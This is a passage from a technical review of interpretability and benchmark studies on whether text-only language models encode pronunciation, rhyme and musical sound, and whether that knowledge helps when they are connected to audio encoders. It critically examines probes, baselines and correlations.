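| BERT | 56.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| GPT-neo-2.7B | 68.2 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 80.8 | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 56.3 | 85.1 |

With normal spelling, the three largest models reached about 80%, and random noise vectors gave about 50%. Both Llama models did best about a fifth of the way through their layers. Liao and Shi conclude that prompt-based tests may underestimate what models encode about pronunciation.

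The scores at the embedding table need a different baseline. As Liao and Shi describe it, the probe reads only the last token's vector. In the embedding table, that vector contains nothing about the first word of the pair, so no probe could tell from it whether the two words rhyme. Yet the probe on Llama-3.1 scored 72.5% there, so it must have used some difference between the second words of rhyming and non-rhyming pairs. The rhyming ones may, for example, have tended to be shorter or more common.

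The BERT results suggest that the probe relies at least partly on length. BERT adds a token's position to its embedding, and its tokeniser normally ends every input with the same marker. When each letter has its own token, the position of that marker shows how many letters the pair has and little else. BERT's starting score was 68.6% whether the separator was a slash, a comma or a dot, as one would expect if the probe used only length.

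A more realistic baseline for this set of words is therefore about 70%, not 50%. Llama-3.1's score of 80% with normal spelling is only modest evidence that the model has compared how the two words sound. A fairer set would match the rhyming and non-rhyming words for length and frequency. Liao and Shi also trained probes on random labels, and these scored at chance, but this does not address the problem because any probe will score at chance on new items with random labels.

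The rule about the last three letters still leaves some spelling clues. "Play" and "day" appear to qualify as a rhyming pair because their last three letters differ ("lay" and "day"), but their last two letters match. It would also help a probe if the non-rhyming pairs seldom shared an ending.

#### Phoneme sequences

For the phoneme task, Liao and Shi used 2,000 common words with transcriptions from the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, where "cat" is K AE T. They numbered the 39 phonemes and represented each word as eight numbers, padding shorter words with zeros. They then used ridge regression to predict the eight numbers from the hidden state. The best R² was 0.39, from Llama-3.1 about 60% of the way through its layers. GPT-2 reached 0.19 and BERT 0.07.

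These figures are hard to interpret. The numbers assigned to phonemes are arbitrary, so a probe that is unsure whether a sound is phoneme 10 or phoneme 20 will minimise its error by predicting 15, which may sound like neither. This makes the results understate the information available to the probe. The zeros make the results look better, since the probe can use the word's length to predict where they begin. Liao and Shi acknowledge that a method that generates a sequence would suit the task better, but they wanted a simple probe that could not learn much itself. A separate linear classifier for each position in the word would have stayed simple and avoided the arbitrary numbers.

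#### Syllables

The syllable probe used the same words and did better, with a best R² of 0.71 for Llama-3.1, 0.63 for GPT-2 and 0.27 for BERT. However, longer words tend to have more syllables, and Liao and Shi did not report how well the number of letters or tokens would predict the syllable count.

### What tokens hide

Splitting words into letters raised the best rhyme score of every model in the table, by 13 points for GPT-2 but only two for Mistral. Liao and Shi infer that ordinary tokens are too coarse for the model to pick out the part of a word that rhymes. ByT5, which processes text byte by byte and so already has the letters separated, reached 81% without slashes, although its larger version has only 580 million parameters.

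This fits the idea that models work out much of a word's pronunciation from its letters. If a model only stored a pronunciation for each whole token, breaking up the token should hurt performance. But the slashes also give the model more tokens in which to process each word, and they make the word's length easier to read. When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably help.

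Token boundaries may matter as well as token size. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch with the syllabification–tokenization alignment distance (STAD). A word with n + 1 letters has n places where a break could go. STAD is the share of those places where tokens and syllables disagree:

STAD = (number of disagreements) / n

"Musical" has seven letters and six possible breaks. Its syllables are mu-si-cal, with breaks after the second and fourth letters. A tokeniser that splits it into "mus" and "ical" puts its only break after the third letter. The two splits disagree in three places, after the second, third and fourth letters, so STAD is 3/6 = 0.5.

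For each model, Liao and Shi compared 1,000 aligned words, with a STAD of 0, and 1,000 misaligned words, with a STAD above 0.25. The probes mostly did better on the aligned words. About a fifth of the way through Llama-3.1, R² for syllables was 0.94 on aligned words and 0.78 on misaligned ones. Llama's best phoneme scores were 0.39 on aligned words and 0.35 on misaligned ones. Mistral showed no clear difference on phonemes, and BERT showed no clear pattern on either task.

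The syllable result is close to circular. When STAD is 0, a word has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can succeed by counting tokens. BERT's probe reached an R² of 0.999 on aligned words in the embedding layer, before any processing, when the position of the last token was already available. The phoneme comparison avoids this flaw and shows a smaller effect. Aligned words may also be shorter and more common, which would make them easier regardless of alignment. Liao and Shi describe their analyses as mostly correlational.

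Words that tokenisers split badly have more relatives in other languages than words they split well, according to a database of cognates and loanwords. "Musical", for example, is related to "muzikál" in Czech and "musikal" in Swedish. This variety of spellings might lead a tokeniser to choose unusual breaks.

### Teaching a model phonetic spelling

Liao and Shi also tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), in which each symbol stands for one sound. They used 3,000 general conversations, 200 questions about rhyme, 500 about syllables and 500 about phonemes. The examples trained the model to write a word in IPA and then reason from it. To decide whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme, for example, it would transcribe both and compare the endings.

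The fine-tuned model did better than the original model on all three tasks when tested on words it had not seen in fine-tuning. Its score fell slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 69.9% to 68.8%, and on a selection of subjects from MMLU, from 65.3% to 64.4%.

A few thousand examples are probably too few to teach English spelling from scratch, so the model must already have encoded much about how to transcribe words. The training seems to have taught it mainly to write out that information and use it. *P-CoT* (2025) starts from the same hypothesis, that models encode information about pronunciation but lack effective strategies for using it. This would help explain why models consistently struggle with phonological questions, as *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* finds.

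### "An hour" and "a university"

Kim and Lee found a cleaner way to separate sound from spelling. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, but the first letter of a few words suggests the wrong choice, as in "an hour" and "a university".

They trained a linear probe on the embeddings of words for which the letter and the sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it only on the exceptions. A probe that had learned to detect vowel letters would get every exception wrong. The probe correctly classified all 41 exceptions for Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5-3B (it missed "heir" and "honors"), and 49 of 50 for Gemma-3-1B.

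This rules out the first letter as an explanation. But Kim and Lee took their labels from text, not from recordings or a pronouncing dictionary. They labelled a word as beginning with a vowel sound if it followed "an" rather than "a" at least 95% of the time in Wikipedia. A model trained on similar text could learn directly that "hour" follows "an", so the probe may detect which article a word takes rather than how the word sounds. The two coincide because English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by sound.

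#### Invented tokens

To test whether the models had only memorised an article for each word, Kim and Lee invented tokens. They sampled 500 random embeddings that resembled those of ordinary words, removed each one's component along the probe's direction, and added back a chosen amount. They put each token into a Chinese sentence and asked the models to translate the sentence into English. The models wrote "a" before the invented token when the added amount was small, and mostly "an" when it was large.

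The models had never seen these tokens, so they could not have memorised which article each one takes. They must use a feature that many words share. Kim and Lee found the same kind of effect with patterns in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, such as the French shortening of "le" or "la" to "l'".

A model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee found that its hidden state at that point already contains a prediction of the noun. In the late layers, a linear map's top five guesses included the right word about 90% of the time. When they edited the sound feature of the prediction, the model switched articles in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer. The switch rate was 86% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the mechanism is not limited to small models.

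#### Asking about the sound

Kim and Lee then asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel or consonant sound. Changing the direction had a much weaker and less consistent effect on these answers. Kim and Lee conclude that the feature models use to choose articles is separate from what models can report about sounds. They note that people use a single representation of a word's sound for both.

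This weakens the case for calling the feature phonological. A feature that represented a word's first sound should matter whenever that sound matters, but this one behaves more like a marker for words that take "an". The test is somewhat unfair, however, because an invented token has no spelling, and a model may normally answer such questions by recalling how a word is spelled. One more informative test would be whether the same direction affects alliteration, which depends on first sounds but does not involve articles.

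### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have also used rhyme to study whether language models plan ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line (recounted in Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*). In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

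Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, extended this to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, they averaged the hidden states at the end of lines rhyming with "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it read a new line. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma-2-9B then wrote a line ending in "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". The edit also changed the words before the rhyme, so the model was choosing those words to lead up to it.

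Researchers still disagree about how far ahead models plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme early but rarely plan far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that larger models hold more information at the line break about the coming rhyme. Jacopin could not find a plan there in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Copying the entire hidden state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme changed the ending in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit.

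The planning studies provide only a little evidence about whether models store the sound of a rhyme or just its spelling. Maar and colleagues checked that their edits were not simply inserting a shared final token, since most of their rhyming words were single tokens in the Gemma models and about half were in the others. But most of their ten rhyme groups share a spelling, such as "-ight", "-ake" and "-oat". They also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The published examples of lines written with that feature end in "night", "bright", "light" and "might", and a feature for the letters "ight" would give the same results. Testing whether the feature also responds to "kite" and "white" would distinguish the two explanations.

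### Sound, spelling or memorised lists

The simplest sceptical explanation is that models recover a word's letters and match those. This cannot explain why the embeddings of "hour" and "apple" share a feature that "university" lacks, or why Llama's rhyming head promotes Arabic and Hindi tokens. It could still explain much of the rest, including the results on edits to "leet", the results on front and back vowels, and part of the accuracy on rhymes.

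Another sceptical explanation is that models have memorised pronunciations. Wiktionary and the CMU dictionary are available online, so the models may well have trained on the same transcriptions that the researchers used as correct answers. Holding words out of a probe's training data does not rule this out, because the language model may have seen their transcriptions. Kim and Lee's invented tokens rule out memorised entries, but only for the choice of article.

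Their design could work for rhyme too. One could train a probe on word pairs whose spelling and sound agree, such as "light" and "night" (same ending, rhyme) or "harp" and "drum" (different ending, no rhyme), then test it only on pairs where they conflict, such as "night" and "kite" (different ending, rhyme) or "cough" and "tough" (same ending, no rhyme). A probe that followed spelling would score well below 50%. Adding invented spellings, such as "plome" and "groam", would test whether a model can work out a pronunciation that no dictionary lists.

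Memorised transcriptions are knowledge about sound in one sense, since someone wrote them down after listening to speech. But they only label the phonemes, so a model could know that "leet" and "beat" share the label /i/ without encoding that this vowel is closer to the one in "sit" than to the one in "loot". Llama's vowel layout is the only result here about such relations in a model's vectors, and McLaughlin and colleagues compared it with a chart of tongue positions, not with recordings or listeners' judgements. GPT-4's similarity ratings for consonants came close to human agreement, but those were answers to a prompt. A direct test would fit a linear map from an audio encoder's vectors for spoken vowels to Llama's phoneme vectors, using all but one vowel, and check whether the map predicts the position of the one left out. With so few vowels, the map would have to be very simple, and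 the test would need a control based on the letters that usually spell each vowel.

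## What text-only models represent about music

People who write about music sort it into genres and instrument families, explain how to notate it and build chords, and sometimes describe how it sounds. A text-only model could therefore learn that cellos and violins belong to the same family, or that the notes C, E and G form a major chord, without learning how a cello sounds different from a violin. Most studies of language models and music test knowledge of categories or music theory, and a model could do well on both while representing almost nothing about sound.

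### Genres and instruments as words

In *Evaluation of pretrained language models on music understanding*, Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2024) tested whether text models place related musical terms close together. They made triplets from the genre and instrument branches of AudioSet's label tree, each with an anchor, a positive label near it in the tree, and a negative label further away. An invented example is violin, cello and trumpet. After removing triplets that seemed ambiguous or too hard, they had 13,633 for genres and 37,640 for instruments.

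They tested six small sentence-embedding models, which learn to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. A model got a triplet right if the anchor's vector had a higher cosine similarity with the positive's than with the negative's, so random guessing would get 50% right. The table shows the models' range of accuracy, in per cent.

| Text given to the model | Instruments | Genres |
|---|---|---|
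| Name in a prompt | 62–71 | 67–76 |
| Definition without the name | 68–74 | 69–75 |
| Name and definition | 76–83 | 72–85 |
| Names, some of them negated | 29–41 | 34–43 |

(The published table appears to have the headings of its two genre columns for definitions the wrong way round. The rows above follow the paper's text, which says that leaving out the name always lowered accuracy.)

Vasilakis and colleagues report that the models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, although the standard deviation across 20 prompts was at most 3.7 percentage points. They also report that the models depended on particular words, since accuracy fell whenever a definition left out the name of the instrument or genre. This second criticism seems too strong. On average, definitions without names did better than names alone for instruments (71% against 66%) and about as well for genres, so the models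 must have got useful information from the definitions.

The failure on negation is more serious. A model should place "rock" closer to a related genre than to "not rock", but all six did worse than guessing, probably because "not rock" contains the word "rock". Shared words would also have helped the models in the main test, as with "bass guitar" and "electric guitar", but the main results include no baseline to show how much.

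Even a perfect score would reveal little about sound, because the tree mostly groups instruments by how people play them. AudioSet groups the harpsichord with the organ as keyboard instruments and puts the guitar in another category. But a harpsichord plucks its strings, so its notes die away like a guitar's, while an organ note lasts as long as the player holds the key. A test of sound could use triplets like this one and take the correct answers from listeners. Ngo and Kim used recordings, but their probe's successes with instruments may also reflect shared categories.

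Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, came closer to sound by using words that listeners had chosen to describe 45 recorded performances of nine piano excerpts. Two groups of musicians had sorted the 150 most common words into piles by expressive character. The researchers combined these piles with data on which words described the same performance, then checked whether five embedding models gave each word the same neighbours as the combined data did.

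Three general text models did best, beating CLAP, which was trained on both recordings and text, but none of them matched the agreement between the two groups of musicians. A model can therefore learn from text alone much about which words musicians treat as similar. Matching words to performances is a different task, and when Peter and colleagues used CLAP to compare the recordings with the words for them, the agreement was much weaker and sometimes no better than chance. They suspect that CLAP's audio side is too coarse to distinguish one classical piano performance from another.

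### Notation and music theory

Several formats represent a score as text. ABC writes notes as letters, Humdrum arranges the parts in columns, and MEI and MusicXML use nested tags like those of a web page. *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Pond and Fujinaga, 2025) used all four to test language models on nine of the ten questions from the August 2024 Level 6 theory exam of Canada's Royal Conservatory of Music. The exam covers topics such as intervals, chords, keys and metre. The models answered once without help and once with study guides and up to three worked examples.

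The table gives the scores in per cent, without help and then with it.

| Model | ABC | Humdrum | MEI | MusicXML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 → 48 | 39 → 54 | 39 → 60 | 52 → 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 → 57 | 49 → 74 | 44 → 75 | 35 → 74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 → 35 | 19 → 40 | 30 → 52 | 34 → 54 |

The best score without help was 52%, below the pass mark of 60%. (The paper attributes this score to MEI in its abstract but to MusicXML in its detailed results.) The best score with help was 75%. Students who took Level 6 exams in 2024 averaged 88% without guides.

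Gemini's unaided accuracy ranged from 19% to 39% across formats, even though the music was the same in each. The accuracy of a model that converted every format into one common representation of the music should vary less. Some of the variation may be noise, though, since there were only nine questions and three attempts at each.

These three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the exam with current ones. They are also not text-only, because all three accept images, and GPT-4o and Gemini were trained on audio too.

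*Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (Spanio, Torabi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open text-only models with 14 to 22 billion parameters on scores in LilyPond, a format that resembles computer code. Choosing from four options, the models named the right genre for 79% to 96% of scores and the right composer for 50% to 89%. But they gave the right number of bars at most 3% of the time and almost never found errors the researchers had inserted.

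The high scores may be due in large part to words in the files. A LilyPond file can contain lyrics, instrument names and a header with the title and composer, and Spanio and colleagues do not mention removing these. The low scores are partly due to the test's format, which allowed only 20 tokens per answer and no intermediate steps. Counting hundreds of bars that way would be hard even for a model that understood the music well.

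One task has more to do with the experience of listening. The models had to classify a piano piece as energetic or calm and its mood as positive or negative, which gives four options. The best model scored 42%, two others scored 28% and 30%, and the fourth never gave a valid answer. None could separate positive from negative moods.

Language models have been better at recalling music theory than at applying it. In *Can LLMs "Reason" in Music?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 58% of multiple-choice questions about musical knowledge but only 26% of those that required reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Working step by step raised the scores to 68% and 37%.

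Better scores on such questions would still not be evidence that a model represents sound. *Towards an AI Musician* (2025) describes a program that generates sheet-music questions and their answers from the rules of music theory, without audio. One question in the conservatory exam asks for a melody in C major to be moved to A-flat major, which someone who had never heard a note could learn to do by shifting every note by the same interval.

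Results from models that accept audio also suggest that reading music and hearing it are separate skills. In *LLMs can read music, but struggle to hear it*, Carone, Roman and Ripollés (2026) gave three such models the same rhythm, melody and chord tasks as recordings and as MIDI, a format that lists which notes to play, when and how hard. The study's preprint, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (2025), reports that accuracy was much lower with audio than with MIDI.

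### Music files written by GPT-4

Shin and Kaneko (2025), in *Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music*, looked for musical knowledge in what a model writes. They asked GPT-4 for short pieces in 325 combinations of genre and style and turned its answers into 16,250 MIDI files, each with eight bars of melody, chords, bass and drums. They then trained a small neural network to recognise genre and style from these files alone, and tested it on existing MIDI files that GPT-4 had not written.

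The scores are weighted F1, which rises towards 1 as a classifier finds more of each genre's files and makes fewer wrong guesses. Common genres count for more in the score.

| Method | Genre | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Asking GPT-4 to classify the file | 0.150 | 0.108 |
| Network trained on GPT-4's files | 0.453 | 0.352 |
| MusicBERT, trained on the benchmark's own files | 0.784 | 0.645 |

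GPT-4's files therefore seem to differ by genre in some of the ways other music does, even though GPT-4 was poor at naming a file's genre. All its pieces used the same tempo and the same few instruments, so the differences must lie in the notes and rhythms. GPT-4 could have learned these differences from chord charts, tablature and theory lessons that people post online.

The comparison with chance may be too generous. The chance score of 0.077 assumes 13 equally common genres. If one genre made up 60% of the test files, a program that always guessed it would score 0.45. The network was trained on equal numbers of each genre, which should not have biased it towards the most common one in the test files, but separate scores for each genre would be more convincing.

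Despite its title, Shin and Kaneko's paper tests GPT-4's output, not its internal representations. They describe GPT-4's training as text-only, although it also included images. Most importantly, a model could learn which notes go with "jazz" or "country" without representing how the music sounds.

### Identifying artists from lyrics

*Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) might seem to show that a text model's vectors contain something about an artist's sound. The researchers examined ACE-Step 1.5, which turns lyrics into recorded songs. They collected the lyrics of 20 songs by each of 100 artists, disguised any mention of the artist's own name, and trained linear probes to identify the artist from the lyrics alone. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

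A probe on word counts was right for 8.5% of songs. A probe on pretrained token embeddings from Qwen3, a text-only model, was right for 15.3%. A probe on the output of ACE-Step's lyric encoder, which takes those embeddings as input, was right for 34.4%.

The result for Qwen3 does not require any information about sound. Vohra and colleagues averaged the vectors over each lyric. Suppose a lyric has T tokens, and token w occurs n_w times and has the embedding e_w. The average vector a, and the score that a probe with weights v gives it, are

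a = (1/T) Σ n_w e_w,  v · a = (1/T) Σ n_w (v · e_w)

The score is a weighted count of tokens that does not depend on their order, so it cannot reflect phrasing or rhyme scheme. Its main advantage over ordinary word counts is that similar words get similar weights. If an artist's training songs mention trucks, a new song about pickups will also count as evidence for that artist. This helps a lot when the probe has only about 16 training songs per artist.

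Artists also differ in subject, slang and favourite phrases. Among the 20 hip-hop artists, word counts alone identified the right artist 40% of the time.

The lyric encoder's higher score is harder to interpret. The encoder is part of a music generator, so it may have learned connections between lyrics and recordings. But it can also use word order, and it may have trained on the same songs. Running the lyrics through all of Qwen3's layers, not just its embedding table, would show how much a text-only model gains from context.

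Some information about the artist reached the generated audio. A probe identified the artist from another music model's vectors for the generated songs 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. This shows that ACE-Step's vocal output differs between different artists' lyrics. Vohra and colleagues define artist identity as the name attached to the lyrics and deliberately assume nothing about how it relates to sound.

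### Probes of models trained on music

Researchers have tested for musical sound much more directly in models trained on audio. *Do music generation models encode music theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips in which each set isolates one musical concept. The chord clips, for example, cover 12 root notes, four chord types, three arrangements of the notes and 92 instruments, at a fixed tempo, so a probe can't rely on a typical instrument or speed to recognise minor chords.

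The SynTheory study played four-second clips to two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen, averaged each layer's hidden states over time, and trained probes to identify the musical concept. The probes for the generators were small non-linear networks. The tempo probe was trained on the middle 70% of a range from 50 to 210 beats per minute and tested on the slower and faster tempos. The table gives R² for tempo and accuracy for notes and chords, and the average covers all seven SynTheory concepts.

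| Source of the vectors | Notes | Chords | Tempo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| MusicGen, small | 0.897 | 0.990 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen, large | 0.866 | 0.989 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| Hand-designed audio features | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

The hand-designed features in the last row are standard measurements of a recording, such as the energy at each of the 12 note names, and they did about as well as MusicGen. The answers are largely present in the signal already, so a high score mainly shows that the model has preserved them.

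*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* goes further by editing the hidden states of another audio generator. It adds the directions that linear probes had found for instruments, vocals and genre, which changes how strongly those features appear in the output.

*Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* examines how Jukebox and MusicGen represent notes. The researchers played 36 notes over three octaves on each of 92 instruments, reduced the hidden states to three dimensions, and fitted a helix to the points. They scored the fit by the inverse of the average squared error, so a higher score means a better fit. The score averaged 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, compared with 0.371 for random points.

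That random baseline is easy to beat, because the researchers kept the best score across all layers and ten choices of dimensions for the models but apparently didn't do the same for the random points. Jukebox beat the baseline on every set of sounds they report, including pure tones, where it scored 0.619. The evidence is much stronger for sounds with high scores, such as the Hammond organ at 9.41.

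In their tests with artificial sounds, the clearest helix came from notes that combined a basic frequency with half, twice, four times and eight times that frequency. Two such notes an octave apart share four of their five frequencies. The helix may therefore partly reflect physical overlap between the sounds, which is absent from a text-only model's input.

Models trained on musical symbols fall between these audio models and ordinary language models. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) reports that linear probes on one such model identified whether a chorale was major or minor with 82.1% accuracy (chance was 50%) and its key with 65.5% (chance was 5.6%). Storan and colleagues found the circle of fifths in the hidden states of ChordBERT, a model trained on chord sequences. They also found it in simple counts of Bach's chords. Both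 models were trained on music in symbolic form, whereas general language models learn about music mostly from what people write about it.

### A comparable test for text-only models

Nobody appears to have trained a probe to read pitch, chord type or tempo from the hidden states of a general text-only model. In the closest work, Singh and Chopra found that Qwen3-4B arranges tones in order of pitch, but their prompts contained the frequencies. A text version of SynTheory would have the same problem if the prompt said "a C minor chord", because the probe could just detect the word "minor".

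Researchers could list a chord's notes in the prompt without naming the chord, then test the probe on root notes it was not trained on. Success would show that the model derives the chord type from the notes, but it could still be using a rule about intervals. To test for a representation of sound, researchers could have the probe predict how harsh listeners find unfamiliar combinations of notes, then compare its predictions with those of a formula that uses only the intervals.

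Pitch would need different controls. The note names from A to G are in both alphabetical and pitch order, so a line of note names might reflect only the alphabet. A circle of 12 notes would not be conclusive either. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that even GPT-2, which could barely do calendar arithmetic, places weekdays and months on circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, then converts the sum back to a month. A model could count semitones the same way.

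The octave would be a more informative test. MIDI identifies notes by number, and notes 60 and 72 are an octave apart but share no digits. If a model's vectors for these two notes were unusually close, and its vectors for prices of 60 and 72 dollars were not, the model would have learned something specific to music, though possibly from a textbook.

Tempo may be the best musical property to probe for, because a song's title rarely reveals its speed. Researchers could train a linear probe to predict tempos measured from recordings, using a model's vectors for titles and artists, and then test it on songs by artists not in the training set. The songs would have to be obscure, since websites list the tempos of popular ones. The probe would also have to do better than one given only each song's genre, because drum and bass, for example, is almost certain to be fast.

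## Whether knowledge of sound in text helps a model that is given audio

Many systems that answer questions about recordings are built around a text-only language model, called the backbone. Developers attach an audio encoder to it through a connector, a smaller network that turns the encoder's vectors into input the backbone can use. If training on text gives a backbone usable knowledge of sound, backbones with more of this knowledge should make better audio language models.

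*How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* is the most direct test of this. The researchers measured what 12 open text models knew about sound and connected eight of them to the same audio encoder. Models that knew more tended to do better with recordings (correlations between 0.71 and 0.82). Their knowledge of sound may not be the reason, though, because such models tend to be better at most other things too.

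### AKB-2000

To measure knowledge, the researchers built AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Its 48 topics fall into six categories: everyday sounds, phonetics, music, audio quality, technical knowledge, and paralinguistics (what a voice conveys apart from the words). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the questions. Two people with a background in audio checked each question, and the researchers kept only the ones that both accepted.

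The open models scored from 45.9% (Llama-2-7B) to 86.4% (Phi-4-14B). Size explained only part of the range. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.1%, although they are about the same size and came out around the same time.

Every open model scored 11 to 24 points lower on phonetics than on everyday sounds. On average, they correctly answered 48.7% of the questions about rhyme and 49.1% of those about syllables and stress. The researchers conclude that models don't learn from text which words sound alike. That may be too strong, since probes have found more information about pronunciation in such models than their answers show. The paper describes phonetics as 10 to 15 points behind every other category, but its table shows that scores on technical questions were nearly as low, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on those than on phonetics.

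Five proprietary models scored between 92% and 96%. These scores are poor evidence about learning from text, because three of the five were used to help write the questions and some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were also trained on audio. These problems don't affect the correlations with audio performance, which use only open models.

### Answering from written descriptions

The researchers also tested whether models could apply such knowledge to particular recordings, using 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR. Both cover speech, music and other sounds, but MMAR is meant to require more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a detailed description of each clip's sound sources, timing, spoken words and speaking style, and the language models answered from the description alone.

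In an invented example, the description mentions echoing footsteps and a voice announcing a platform, and the question asks where the recording was made. A model trained on text about railway stations can answer without the audio. The open models scored 43.2% to 66.8% on MMAU and 47.1% to 64.3% on MMAR.

### The frozen-model connector

For the test with real audio, the researchers froze the language model and the audio encoder, Whisper-large-v3, and trained only the connector between them. They followed the method developed in *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The language model first reads a prompt and a text description of a training clip, such as "A helicopter vibrates loudly", and writes a reply. The recording then replaces the description, and training adjusts the connector until the language model gives much the same reply.

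In the 2025 version, the connector takes hidden states h^(ℓ) from four of Whisper's layers. For each layer it has 64 trainable vectors, Q^(ℓ), which gather information from the whole clip through a small attention network called a Q-Former. A weighted sum combines the layers, and a linear map gives the result the same length as the language model's token embeddings:

f^(ℓ) = Q-Former(Q^(ℓ), h^(ℓ)),  F = Linear(Σ_ℓ α^(ℓ) f^(ℓ)),  Σ_ℓ α^(ℓ) = 1

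The language model receives the 64 vectors in F as if they were the embeddings of 64 tokens. If p is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the target reply, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | p, F, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

As in Ngo and Kim's probe, both models stay fixed, so training the connector can't add facts about sound to the language model. For example, if the language model doesn't encode the fact that harps have strings before training, it still won't afterward.

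The differences matter more for interpreting the scores. The connector is non-linear, and in the 2025 version it had 131 million trainable parameters. Its training signal passes through the whole language model. The connector can therefore work even if the two spaces have different shapes. It could map harp recordings to any vectors that make the model write "harp", even if they are far from the ones for "guitar".

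Lu and colleagues found some evidence that the language model's own layers produce much of the match between recordings and text, rather than the connector simply translating recordings into word embeddings. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the model's vectors for recordings with its vectors for sentences such as "There is a cat". Matching was close to chance in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 22 of 32.

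The test also has no held-out classes. The 2025 training data drew on AudioSet, FSD50K and dozens of other collections, so the connector was probably trained on examples of most common sounds. A good score shows that a model can use what the connector supplies, but not that its knowledge from text would let it identify an unfamiliar sound.

A connector can be trained without recordings. In *MATS*, Wang, Hou and colleagues trained an audio language model on text alone. They used CLAP, which maps captions and recordings into a shared space, so the link to sound still came from CLAP's training on audio.

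### Results for eight backbones

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Text" means the model read Gemini's descriptions, and "audio" means it received the recording through the connector.

| Backbone | AKB-2000 | MMAU, text | MMAU, audio | MMAR, text | MMAR, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 86.4 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
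| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 64.5 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 70.0 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 44.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 53.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 47.7 |

With audio, the best and worst backbones differed by about ten points on MMAU. On MMAR, every model scored 4 to 14 points higher with a description than with the recording. The connected systems were therefore losing information that the language models could have used as text.

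The ten-point gap may not be stable. Lu and colleagues had earlier compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B in a very similar set-up, using 500,000 training examples, and found a gap of only 2.9 points (57.3% against 54.4%). The finished DeSTA2.5-Audio model scores 57.5% in the 2025 paper and 66.0% in the 2026 one, so the scoring or the benchmark may have changed in between.

The sample of eight models is also very small. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.75 between AKB-2000 and MMAU with audio, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 0.10 to 0.95. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and four of them are Qwen models.

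The models also fall into two groups, with three scoring around 69% on AKB-2000 and five scoring 79% or more. Among the five, AKB-2000 scores have a correlation of −0.04 with MMAU and 0.35 with MMAR. A narrow range of scores weakens correlations, so this doesn't refute the overall pattern, but most of that pattern comes from the difference between the two groups. A developer could have used AKB-2000 to avoid Llama-3.1-8B. It would have been little help in choosing among the better models, since Phi-4-14B had the highest AKB-2000 score but came fifth on MMAU with audio.

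### General ability as a common cause

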